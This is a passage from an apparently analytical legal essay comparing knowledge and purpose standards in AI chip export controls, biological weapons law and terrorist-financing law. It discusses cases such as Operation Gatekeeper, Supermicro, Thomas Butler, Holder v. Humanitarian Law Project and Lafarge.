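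BIS could make this presumption because it concerns chips that already exist, and investigators can examine how a factory made them. Nobody can inspect the future uses of an untrained model, so much less evidence would support a similar presumption about "models trained for Chinese companies".

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

The presumption about Huawei followed a discovery in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a processor made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei without a license since 2020. TSMC had made the processor for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

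TSMC knew that a little-known Chinese designer was ordering a large AI processor in great quantity, but nobody has shown publicly that it knew where the processors would go. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. In the same report, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million of the processors. He argued that it should not have made an AI chip for a Chinese firm given the risk of diversion to Huawei. This is a negligence argument, which could support a civil fine but not a criminal charge.

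BIS responded by relying less on what manufacturers know. In November 2024 it sent TSMC a notice letter that stopped shipments of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued a rule under which factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data center chips, so TSMC can no longer rely on a customer's word that a large processor is for something harmless. A factory can overcome the presumption in specified ways, for example by working with a designer the US government has approved. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed those ways further, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

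### Evidence of knowledge in the smuggling cases

Prosecutors have had much better evidence against smugglers. In Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice, Hsu and others knowingly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Covering Katy, a local news site, reported that Hsu had acknowledged in writing that regulated products could not leave the United States without a license. That acknowledgment helps prove willfulness because it shows Hsu knew the law as well as the chips' destination.

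The packaging provided more evidence. Workers replaced Nvidia's labels with the invented brand "SANDKYAN" and declared the goods as "computer parts", according to investigators in FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), they accuse Yuan of helping to organize sham inspections and of telling inspectors not to reveal that the chips were going to China. Both men pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reported.

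The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro, a California manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company posed as the end user and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants discussed delivery locations in China in encrypted messages and that Sun helped prepare thousands of dummy servers for inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker working on the dummies, and prosecutors say the two used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers.

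Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

The indictment also bears on when a company counts as knowing about a diversion. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how Supermicro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had room for the servers. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it. That is plausible, since the dummy servers would have been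 unnecessary if the people they were meant to fool had known about the plan. But if the allegations are true, a member of Supermicro's board knew about the scheme, and officials could attribute that knowledge to the firm.

More cases are pending. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over chips allegedly bound for China through Thailand, according to NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged* (2026). On October 1, 2026, agents arrested the owner of a California company on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

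In the two cases with guilty pleas, the chips were on the control list and needed a license for China. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendants knew where the chips were going and knew that sending them there was illegal, but not what anyone planned to train. These cases therefore don't test the May 2025 statement. The defendants also left evidence by trying to hide what they were doing. A firm that sells openly to a foreign data center and asks no questions would be much harder to prosecute.

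The Megaspeed case shows how a government inquiry can change what a seller knows. US officials began looking into Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, in 2024. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that they asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month. Although a request for records isn't a notice letter, a seller that received one would find it hard to claim later that it had suspected nothing. The New York Times has since reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer contacted investigators. The department says it acted "strictly by the book", and no charges were public as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its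 transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked from press reports and online sales listings. The Supermicro indictment makes the middle of the range look believable. A single buyer in that case spent $2.5 billion over two years, enough for roughly 40,000 to 67,000 chips if a server with eight chips costs between $300,000 and $500,000.

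### The rules in December 2026

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China, on the same day that prosecutors announced the Gatekeeper case. The following January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for chips about as powerful as the H200. Exporters still need a license, so the change did not make earlier smuggling lawful.

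The license requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but for a while exporters had reason to be unsure of that. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed it on May 31, 2026, and that officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap. Morrison Foerster attributes some of the confusion to the Diffusion Rule, which restated older guidance and then remained in the regulations but was not enforced. Such confusion could help an exporter defend itself against a criminal charge.

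Sales inside the United States are another weak point. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the US had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

The biggest change is the rule on remote access, in force since November 19, 2026. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips anywhere if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate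 parent is in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% of rated speed, that many would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. Data centers that operate as a linked network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings.

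The rule requires knowledge of much simpler facts than the May 2025 statement does. The exporter needs to know who the data center's customers are and roughly how much computing they will get. Nobody has to predict whether a model will help a weapons program. The rule should therefore be far easier to enforce, but it also covers a lot of harmless work. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, and reviews license applications case by case.

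The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires exporters and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers' ownership, even without a red flag. If a data center starts serving a covered customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get a license. Centers that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, or until February 17, 2027. Separately, BIS now requires a license, based only on destination and ownership, for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies whose ultimate parent is American are exempt from this requirement.

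Companies may challenge parts of the new rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote access arrangements "contestable". The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would add remote access to the export control statute and give the rule a stronger legal basis.

Other bills would limit the government's discretion or give sellers better information. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block licenses for AI chips to China, much as it reviews arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in January 2026, and the Senate bill, US Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), went to the Banking Committee on April 30. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require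 advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, so a seller that could see its chips had moved to China could no longer say it didn't know.

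## Biological weapons law: the purpose of the work

Under the remote access rule, BIS doesn't have to predict what a customer will do with a model. Biological weapons law has to address that kind of question, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons program may keep the same germs and grow them in the same kind of tanks. The main treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, therefore bans biological agents based on why someone has them.

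### The general-purpose criterion

Under Article I, each member country promises never to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include preventing disease and protecting against attack. Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion. A hospital could easily justify keeping a few vials of anthrax bacteria to check its diagnostic tests, but it could not justify keeping a thousand liters.

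The definition's wording concerns whether a justification exists, so an outsider could compare the size of the tank with the number of tests the hospital runs, without knowing what anyone there was thinking. This is slightly different from an intent-based definition, which is how *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding) and most people in the field describe it.

The second paragraph of Article I bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". It contains no exception for protective work.

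The criterion's main advantage is that it doesn't need updating as technology changes. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues argue in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* that it covers germs built from DNA made to order by a company, a technology that didn't exist in 1972. Article I applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", and member countries have confirmed at review conferences that it extends to all relevant scientific developments. A compute threshold, by contrast, starts going out of date as soon as a legislature sets it.

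The disadvantage of such general words is that countries can disagree about what they cover. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft. Bijl and colleagues recount that Denmark and the Netherlands held that the treaty did not cover insects.

### Two crimes in American law

The BWC binds governments and requires them to stop people on their territory from doing what it forbids. Congress met this requirement with the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which became section 175 of title 18. Since 2001 the section has contained two main crimes.

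The first, in section 175(a), requires a weapon purpose. According to the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), it punishes anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The statute defines that phrase to include possession for anything other than protective, research or other peaceful purposes. The law firm Patterson Belknap's *Circuit Affirms Conviction Under Biological Weapons Act* describes how a federal appeals court applied this definition to a man named Le, who had tried to acquire the poison ricin. The weapon element was met unless Le wanted the ricin for genuine research or another peaceful purpose. On that reading, prosecutors don't have to identify a target, but they do have to prove why the defendant wanted the material.

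The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 added the second crime, section 175(b), which carries up to ten years in prison. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it covers anyone who knowingly possesses an agent whose type or amount, under the circumstances, is "not reasonably justified" by research or another peaceful purpose. In *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2004), the Congressional Research Service described it as the broader prohibition.

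If the police find a jar of a dangerous toxin in a man's garage, and he has never told anyone what it is for, a prosecutor can convict him under 175(a) only by persuading the jury that he had a non-peaceful purpose, probably from messages, purchases or grudges. Under 175(b), the prosecutor can show that he knew what was in the jar and that he has no laboratory, project or patients. An expert can testify about how much of the toxin real research needs. The text doesn't settle whether he must also realize that the amount is unjustified, but the word "reasonably" suggests that the jury can judge for itself whether it is.

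The case of Larry Wayne Harris shows why Congress wanted the second crime. Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail in 1995 and claimed to be researching a book. Possessing the bacteria was not yet a federal crime unless they were meant for use as a weapon. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*, he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud over his order and got 18 months' probation.

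Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, was one of the first people charged with unjustified possession. His professor had told him to clear out a freezer, and he kept two vials of anthrax-infected animal tissue that he should have destroyed. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2003) reported that the samples posed no direct health threat, though officials argued that someone could have grown anthrax from them. Foral avoided a trial by agreeing to community service. His case shows that the possession rule makes it easier to prosecute careless students as well as people like the man in the garage.

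In a San Francisco toxin case covered by Courthouse News, District Judge Vincent Chhabria wrote that both subsections of section 175 "present serious vagueness issues" and that 175(b) was especially hard to understand. He still refused to dismiss the charges, because anyone of ordinary intelligence would know not to keep as many as two thousand lethal doses of a toxin without a peaceful purpose. That reasoning is fair for two thousand doses, but it gives little guidance to a scientist unsure how many old samples are too many.

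### What the Butler case was finally about

Thomas Butler was chief of infectious diseases at Texas Tech University's medical school and an expert on plague. In April 2002 he worked with plague patients in Tanzania and brought cultures back to Texas. According to the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Butler* (2005), the Food and Drug Administration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Army had reportedly encouraged his research there.

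On January 13, 2003, Butler reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. FBI agents arrived within hours. He eventually told them that the vials weren't missing and that he had destroyed them by accident.

The investigation soon spread to Butler's finances. Four days before the report, the university had written to him about payments from drug companies. One company paid the university $2,400 for each patient in a study and, under a separate "shadow" contract, paid Butler another $2,400. A colleague on the same study therefore seemed to have twice Butler's budget. When an administrator offered to get him more money, Butler allegedly declined and said he would negotiate his own contracts. Prosecutors used the university's rules on outside income to help show that he acted intentionally.

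Prosecutors charged him with 69 counts, none of which alleged that he wanted a weapon. The jury convicted him of 47, and 44 of those were about the contracts. The other three concerned a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania: exporting them illegally, breaking the rules on transporting hazardous materials, and making a false statement on the waybill. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of nine other transport charges. He received two years in prison, a $15,000 fine and an order to repay the university $38,675.

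The export conviction resembles the licensing cases against chip smugglers. Plague bacteria are on the control list, so Butler needed permission to send them regardless of his reason, even to a country where he was studying how to treat plague.

*The Case of Thomas Butler*, from the Federation of American Scientists, called the government's pursuit of Butler heavy-handed. It quoted the sentencing judge, who acknowledged that Butler's research had saved millions of lives.

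The prosecution of Steven Kurtz, an artist at the University at Buffalo, was similar but had weaker evidence. He had obtained bacteria for a biotechnology exhibit, and FBI tests found them harmless. A grand jury refused to indict him on bioterrorism charges, according to Opinio Juris' *The Collapse of the “Bioterror” Case Against Dr. Steven Kurtz* (2008). Prosecutors then charged him with mail and wire fraud, on the theory that the geneticist who gave him the cultures, worth $256, had broken a contract with their supplier. A judge dismissed the indictment in April 2008, nearly four years after the charges, as CAA News Today's *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed* (2008) reported.

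The purpose test arguably worked in both cases, since neither man was convicted of bioterrorism, but it didn't protect them from prosecution. Fraud and shipping offenses leave a paper trail, and prosecutors who suspect a bad purpose but can't prove it will often charge whatever offenses the documents support.

### The biodefense projects of 2001

Prosecutors and juries decide whether a scientist's purpose is peaceful, but a government that does the work itself usually decides alone. On September 4, 2001, the New York Times reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad disclosed three secret American projects that raised questions about this practice.

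In Clear Vision, which ran from 1997 to 2000, the CIA paid the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, to build and test a model of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. In Bacchus, the Pentagon assembled a small germ production plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same undetected. The plant made only harmless microbes. Jefferson was a Defense Intelligence Agency plan to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax bacteria that Russian scientists had described and check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

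Defenders of the projects relied on the word "protective" in Article I. They argued that a country can't prepare for a weapon it doesn't understand, and that the quantities were small. Officials also pointed out that the bomblet had no fuse and could not have worked as a bomb. Government lawyers had reviewed and approved the work.

Critics included some officials who had objected inside the Clinton administration. The critics' best argument concerned Clear Vision, because the treaty's exception for protective purposes appears in the paragraph about germs but not in the paragraph about weapons. The treaty's phrase "designed to use" can refer either to the bomblet's design, which would make the copy a device for spreading disease in war no matter who built it, or to the builder's aim, which would make it test equipment. Bacchus is much easier to defend, since a plant full of harmless microbes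 violates neither paragraph on any ordinary reading.

Elisa Harris, who had handled biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council, criticized the secrecy. BWC members are supposed to declare their biodefense programs every year, and the United States had not declared these projects. Many critics added that Washington would have accused Iran or Iraq of cheating if either had secretly built the same things. They seem to be right, which is a serious problem for a purpose test. Anyone, including an AI developer, can call their research defensive, and here the government making that claim was also the only one checking it.

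### A treaty without inspectors

The BWC has no inspectorate. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that members are only encouraged to follow confidence-building measures, such as the annual declarations. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran the largest germ weapons program in history, much of it behind a civilian front. Russia's president admitted this in 1992.

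Governments did try to add verification. In 1991 they set up an expert group to study the technical options, and a second body, the BWC Ad Hoc Group, later tried to negotiate a binding protocol. Its members could not even agree on whether to define the terms in Article I. The group's record includes one view that definitions would indirectly amend the treaty and another that they were indispensable for verification.

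Both sides had a point. An inspector who finds a large tank needs some idea of how much is too much. But a fixed limit would turn the general-purpose criterion into a quantity threshold, and a cheating government would then know how much it could safely keep.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. Six weeks later, the Times reported that a significant reason for the rejection was the wish to keep projects like Clear Vision secret.

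The test compares what a laboratory has with what its stated work requires. Without inspections, outsiders can see neither, so the test is very hard to apply to a country that denies everything. False accusations are also hard to disprove. In 2022 Russia told the UN Security Council that it had found American-backed weapons programs in Ukraine. Other governments rejected the claim as disinformation, but the treaty had no inspectors who could settle the dispute.

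In 2022, the treaty's members created a working group on strengthening it. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the group began drafting text in 2025 but ended the year deadlocked, without adopting a final report. That September, President Trump announced at the UN that his administration would use AI to help uphold the ban, which NTI welcomed. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) are more cautious in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, describing proposals to detect weapons programs with AI as largely untested and sometimes politically contentious. They see more immediate uses in checking laboratory records and countries' own reports for inconsistencies. Someone would still have to explain any inconsistencies the software found.

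### Lists, forecasts and DNA orders

Because purpose is so hard to check, American law also uses a list. According to the CDC, acts of Congress in 1996, 2001 and 2002 built up the rules on "select agents", which are dangerous germs and toxins that laboratories must register to hold. Under section 175b, knowingly possessing a select agent without a required registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the owner only wants to cure the disease. Anyone who transfers one commits a crime if they know, or have "reasonable cause to believe", that the recipient isn't registered. For smallpox virus, Congress set a minimum of 25 years for knowing possession, and the only exception is work under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services.

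A list is much easier to enforce than a purpose test, as long as somebody maintains it. emptywheel's *In Dismissing Ricin Charge Against White Supremacist, Judge Throws Enforcement of Bioterrorism* (2018) describes a charge that was dismissed because the health department had renumbered its regulations and the statute no longer referred to the section that listed ricin. The judge observed that Congress had had 14 years to fix this, and suggested that it might have thought section 175 was enough for people who wanted ricin for "nefarious purposes". Congress corrected the reference the following July.

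Lists can also include too much. Regulators shortened the select-agent list in 2012 and put the most dangerous entries in a top tier with stricter security, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*.

Lists and purpose tests deal poorly with well-intentioned research that produces dangerous results. The US government has used forecasts to oversee such research. A White House policy of May 2024 covered "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate work whose results others could misuse. Scientists and their institutions had to assess whether a project could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce certain outcomes, and whether someone could readily misapply them. If both were true, the project needed a risk management plan before it could proceed.

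This is close to a negligence standard, because it depends on what a competent reviewer would expect. Neither the scientist's good intentions nor a sincere failure to see the danger settles the matter. The standard also applies before there are any results to examine, and an AI developer about to start a training run is in the same position. But the policy worked through research funding, so a laboratory that took no federal money could mostly ignore it. People are also bad at predicting surprising results, which are often the dangerous ones.

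The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The office missed that deadline, which left universities planning around rules that were due to change.

The order covers work that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" one of several listed outcomes. "Seek" is a purpose test, but "achieve" requires no mental state. The order therefore covers a team that gets such a result by accident, and a scientist who gets one can't avoid the order by claiming to have wanted something else. Unlike the 2024 wording, it doesn't cover a team that neither wants a dangerous result nor has obtained one yet, however predictable the result may be.

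Companies that make DNA to order combine these approaches. They compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. They treat a worrying match like a red flag in export control, asking what the DNA is for and whether an institution supports the order. A university laboratory with a registered project can usually answer these questions in one email.

Alexanian and colleagues argue that such screening is a good way for countries to meet their treaty obligations. Article III forbids members to transfer banned agents to "any recipient whatsoever", and screening can stop dangerous orders without hampering harmless ones. They want BWC members to recognize this explicitly and to harmonize their rules. In the United States, a 2024 framework required recipients of federal research money to buy from suppliers that screened. The May 2025 order gave the science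 office 90 days to revise that framework, and the office missed that deadline as well. Customers who pay privately can still look for a supplier with weaker screening.

### Biological AI models

Authors disagree about whether the 1972 definition is adequate for AI. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a paper from a competition for young biosecurity researchers, argues that technology is outpacing the definition and leaving an "accountability vacuum". It proposes expanding the treaty to cover harm to infrastructure and "cyber-biothreats".

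Bijl and colleagues, writing the same year, think the definition is adequate. They argue that a pathogen is still a biological agent if an AI model designed it or an automated laboratory made it, and that what matters is the purpose of the people using it.

They are right about the pathogen, but the criterion is harder to apply to the model. A file of model weights is not a microbe or a toxin, and it is hard to call it equipment "designed to use" one. The quantity test doesn't work either. An inspector can compare a tank of bacteria with a hospital's needs, but one copy of a model is enough for any purpose, peaceful or hostile. Under the remaining test, "type", a model useful only for making germs more harmful might have no peaceful justification, but a model that can do that will generally help with vaccines too.

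The rules on assistance fit AI development better. Article III also forbids members to assist any state "in any way" in making biological weapons, and section 175(a) makes it a crime to knowingly help "a foreign state or any organization" make them. Like the export rule on support by US persons, section 175(a) could already cover an American company that keeps serving a customer it knows is running a biological weapons program. It wouldn't cover a company that merely released a risky model.

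Bijl and colleagues accept that hostile intent is practically impossible to prove, and propose to infer risk from what an auditor can see. Their framework scores a laboratory from one to four on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. A laboratory scores badly if, for example, it holds dangerous agents without a good reason, skips risk assessments or refuses audits. The worst overall tier could justify an international investigation without anyone formally accusing a government of building weapons.

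Replacing intent with visible conduct is sensible, and most of these indicators would make sense for an AI company. The scoring is less convincing. The paper suggests averaging the four scores, so a laboratory with the worst mark for technical risk and perfect marks for everything else would average 1.75, close to the tier for work that is probably peaceful. A well-funded weapons program could also afford excellent paperwork that a poor country's public health laboratory might not, and the paper acknowledges a risk of blurring the line between carelessness and deliberate violations.

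## Terrorist financing law: knowing who receives the money

Laws against financing terrorism depend on the payer's state of mind because the Biological Weapons Convention's test of types and quantities would not work for money. The same thousand dollars could buy flour or pay for a bomb. The laws differ over whether the payer must know what the money will be used for or only who is getting it. Knowledge of the recipient is much easier to prove.

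### The 1999 convention

Article 2 of the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* makes it a crime to provide or collect funds intending them to be used for terrorist acts, or "in the knowledge that they are to be used" for them. Those acts include crimes under a list of earlier treaties, such as hijacking and hostage-taking, and any act meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government.

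Because either intention or knowledge is enough, the crime covers both the supporter who hopes for an attack and the paid courier who knows about the plan and doesn't care. Under the same article, the money doesn't have to have been used. Police can therefore arrest a fundraiser months before an attack, and the crime is complete even if the plotters abandon the plan.

The prosecutor still has to prove what the donor knew about how the money would be used. That is hard when the recipient also runs schools and clinics, because the donor can say the money was for widows. Once the group has pooled its cash, nobody can work out which donation paid for what.

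### Three American crimes

Congress has written the mental state in three different ways, in neighboring sections of the criminal code.

| Section | What the defendant does | What the defendant must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| 2339A (1994) | Provides material support to anyone, or disguises its source | That someone will use it to prepare or carry out a listed terrorist crime |
| 2339B (1996) | Provides material support to a designated foreign terrorist organization | That the group is designated, or that it engages in terrorism |
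| 2339C (2002) | Provides or collects funds | That someone will use them for a terrorist act |

Section 2339C implements the convention and copies most of its wording. The other two sections cover much more than money. "Material support" means almost any property or service, including lodging, training, communications equipment and expert advice, with exceptions for medicine and religious materials.

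The Congressional Research Service (2023) compares the elements of 2339A and 2339B, which differ mainly in what the defendant has to know. Suppose a man sends $500 to a group that runs both a clinic and a militia, and he wants the money to go to the clinic. Under 2339A, a prosecutor would have to show that he knew or intended that the money would support an attack, while under 2339B it is enough that he knew the group carried out bombings. The U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations* sets a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, or life if someone died as a result.

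Under 2339B, a donor is guilty if he knows either that the group is on the government's list or that it has carried out bombings. If he knows about the bombings, he need not have heard of the list, and if he knows the group is listed, it is no defense that he thinks the group is innocent.

A violation of section 2339A is harder to prove, but the section applies no matter who receives the support. The crimes it covers include violations of section 175, which bans biological weapons. A scientist who gives advice knowing that it will help someone make such a weapon could therefore be guilty under 2339A even if the recipient works alone. Section 175's own clause on assistance doesn't cover that case.

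### Why knowing the recipient is enough

The Humanitarian Law Project, an American nonprofit, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to settle disputes through international law and to petition the United Nations. The PKK was on the US list of terrorist organizations. The nonprofit and other plaintiffs asked the courts to rule that, at least when support for a listed group consists of speech, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended to further the group's illegal activities.

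The Supreme Court refused, by six to three. The opinion, in Justia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), relies first on the text. Section 2339B explicitly requires knowledge of the group's link to terrorism. The sections on either side mention intended or known use, so Congress evidently knew how to require that and chose not to do so in 2339B.

The Court also held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech allowed such a broad rule. It accepted Congress's finding that these groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution helps that conduct. The groups do not separate their charitable and military budgets, so a gift to the clinic frees other money for weapons. The Court added that even peaceful cooperation lends a group legitimacy.

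Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent would have required proof that the defendant knew or intended that the support would help the group's terrorism. He did not think the government had shown that lessons in petitioning the UN would help the group commit violence. He seems right about the lessons. The argument that support frees up resources for violence is convincing for cash, but learning to write a petition doesn't give a group more money to spend on explosives.

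Under the ruling, people may still praise the PKK, join it or campaign for its goals on their own. The crime requires giving something to the group, and advocacy counts only if the person coordinates with the group or acts at its direction.

With 2339B, Congress had officials decide in advance which groups people may not support, so that juries wouldn't have to decide the harder question of how someone would use the support. The Secretary of State designates a group based on what it has already done, and courts can review the decision. The Commerce Department's Entity List works similarly in export control. Officials can also extend the crime overnight by adding groups to the list. In February 2025, the State Department designated eight Latin American cartels and gangs, and companies that had been paying them protection money then had to worry about prosecution under 2339B. But a list can't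 cover a group that officials haven't noticed or a person planning an attack alone.

### A lower standard in Britain

British prosecutors have to prove less. Under section 17 of the Terrorism Act 2000, it is a crime to help make money available to someone else while knowing or having "reasonable cause to suspect" that it will or may be used for terrorism.

Sally Lane and John Letts sent or tried to send money to their son Jack, who had gone to territory held by the Islamic State (ISIS) in Syria. Before their trial, they argued that the prosecution had to prove they actually suspected the money might be used for terrorism. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), holding that the jury should ask whether the information the parents had would give a reasonable person cause to suspect this, even if the parents did not. The court said this was not strict liability, because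 liability still depends on what the accused knew at the time.

In 2019 a jury convicted the parents over a payment of £223, acquitted them over another and could not agree on a third. The judge gave them 15-month suspended sentences. Police had warned them not to send money, and such a warning works much like a notice letter to an exporter.

The standard resembles "reason to know" in American regulation, but the word "may" makes it broader still. It would probably cover every large developer if it were used in a law on AI models.

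### Lafarge

The best-known corporate case is that of Lafarge, a French cement maker that had no sympathy for the terrorist groups it paid. Lafarge spent about $680 million on a plant in northern Syria, which opened in 2010. Civil war began the next year, and by 2012 most multinationals had left. Lafarge evacuated its foreign staff but kept the plant open with its Syrian workers.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support to Foreign Terrorist Organizations*, Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary paid ISIS and the al-Nusrah Front about $5.92 million between August 2013 and October 2014. Some of the money was monthly "donations" that let employees and trucks through checkpoints, and some went to suppliers that ISIS controlled. The subsidiary eventually agreed to pay ISIS 750 Syrian pounds for every ton of cement it sold, expecting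 ISIS to block or tax cheaper Turkish cement in return.

Lafarge pleaded guilty in October 2022 to conspiracy under 2339B, as Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Brings First Terrorism Material Support Charge Against a Corporation* notes. For that charge, it was enough that the company knew whom it was paying. The executives' emails showed mainly economic motives, which would have been a strong defense under a standard of purpose, because nobody at Lafarge wanted an attack. Even under 2339A, prosecutors would have had to link the payments to particular kinds of crime.

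The evidence that the executives knew was very strong, partly because they had tried to hide it. They used personal email accounts, arranged false invoices and tried to keep Lafarge's name out of the agreements with ISIS. In October 2014 they also had a middleman sign a termination agreement backdated to August 18, shortly after a UN Security Council resolution against doing business with the two groups. The false date made it look as if he had stopped negotiating with ISIS by then.

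Lafarge's American penalty was $90.78 million in fines and $687 million in forfeiture, according to Fortune (2022), in total about eleven times the $70.3 million in sales the scheme brought in. Because Lafarge pleaded guilty, no American court had to decide whether a company threatened by armed men provides support "knowingly".

A Paris court considered that kind of argument after two human rights organizations, Sherpa and ECCHR, filed a criminal complaint with eleven former employees of the Syrian subsidiary. On April 13, 2026, the court convicted the company and eight individuals of financing terrorism, as Sherpa's and ECCHR's lawyers describe in *An unprecedented verdict* (Kiefer and Lavite, 2026). The former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, received six years in prison and his deputy, Christian Herrault, received five, according to ICTJ's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing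 Jihadists in Syria, Former CEO* (2026).

The defendants said the armed groups had extorted the money, but the judges replied that Lafarge could have closed the plant. Schumacher (2026), in *France*, quotes the presiding judge, who said the payments amounted to "a genuine commercial partnership" with ISIS. That description is hard to dispute because, in the agreement about Turkish cement, Lafarge asked ISIS to act against its competitors, which victims of extortion don't usually do.

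French law follows the convention, so it requires that the payer intended or knew that the money would be used for terrorist acts. According to *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), by the law firm Gide, the court held that paying an organization that the payer knew to be terrorist was enough, whatever the motive and whether or not the group was on any international list. Gide objects that this reduces the mental element to nothing.

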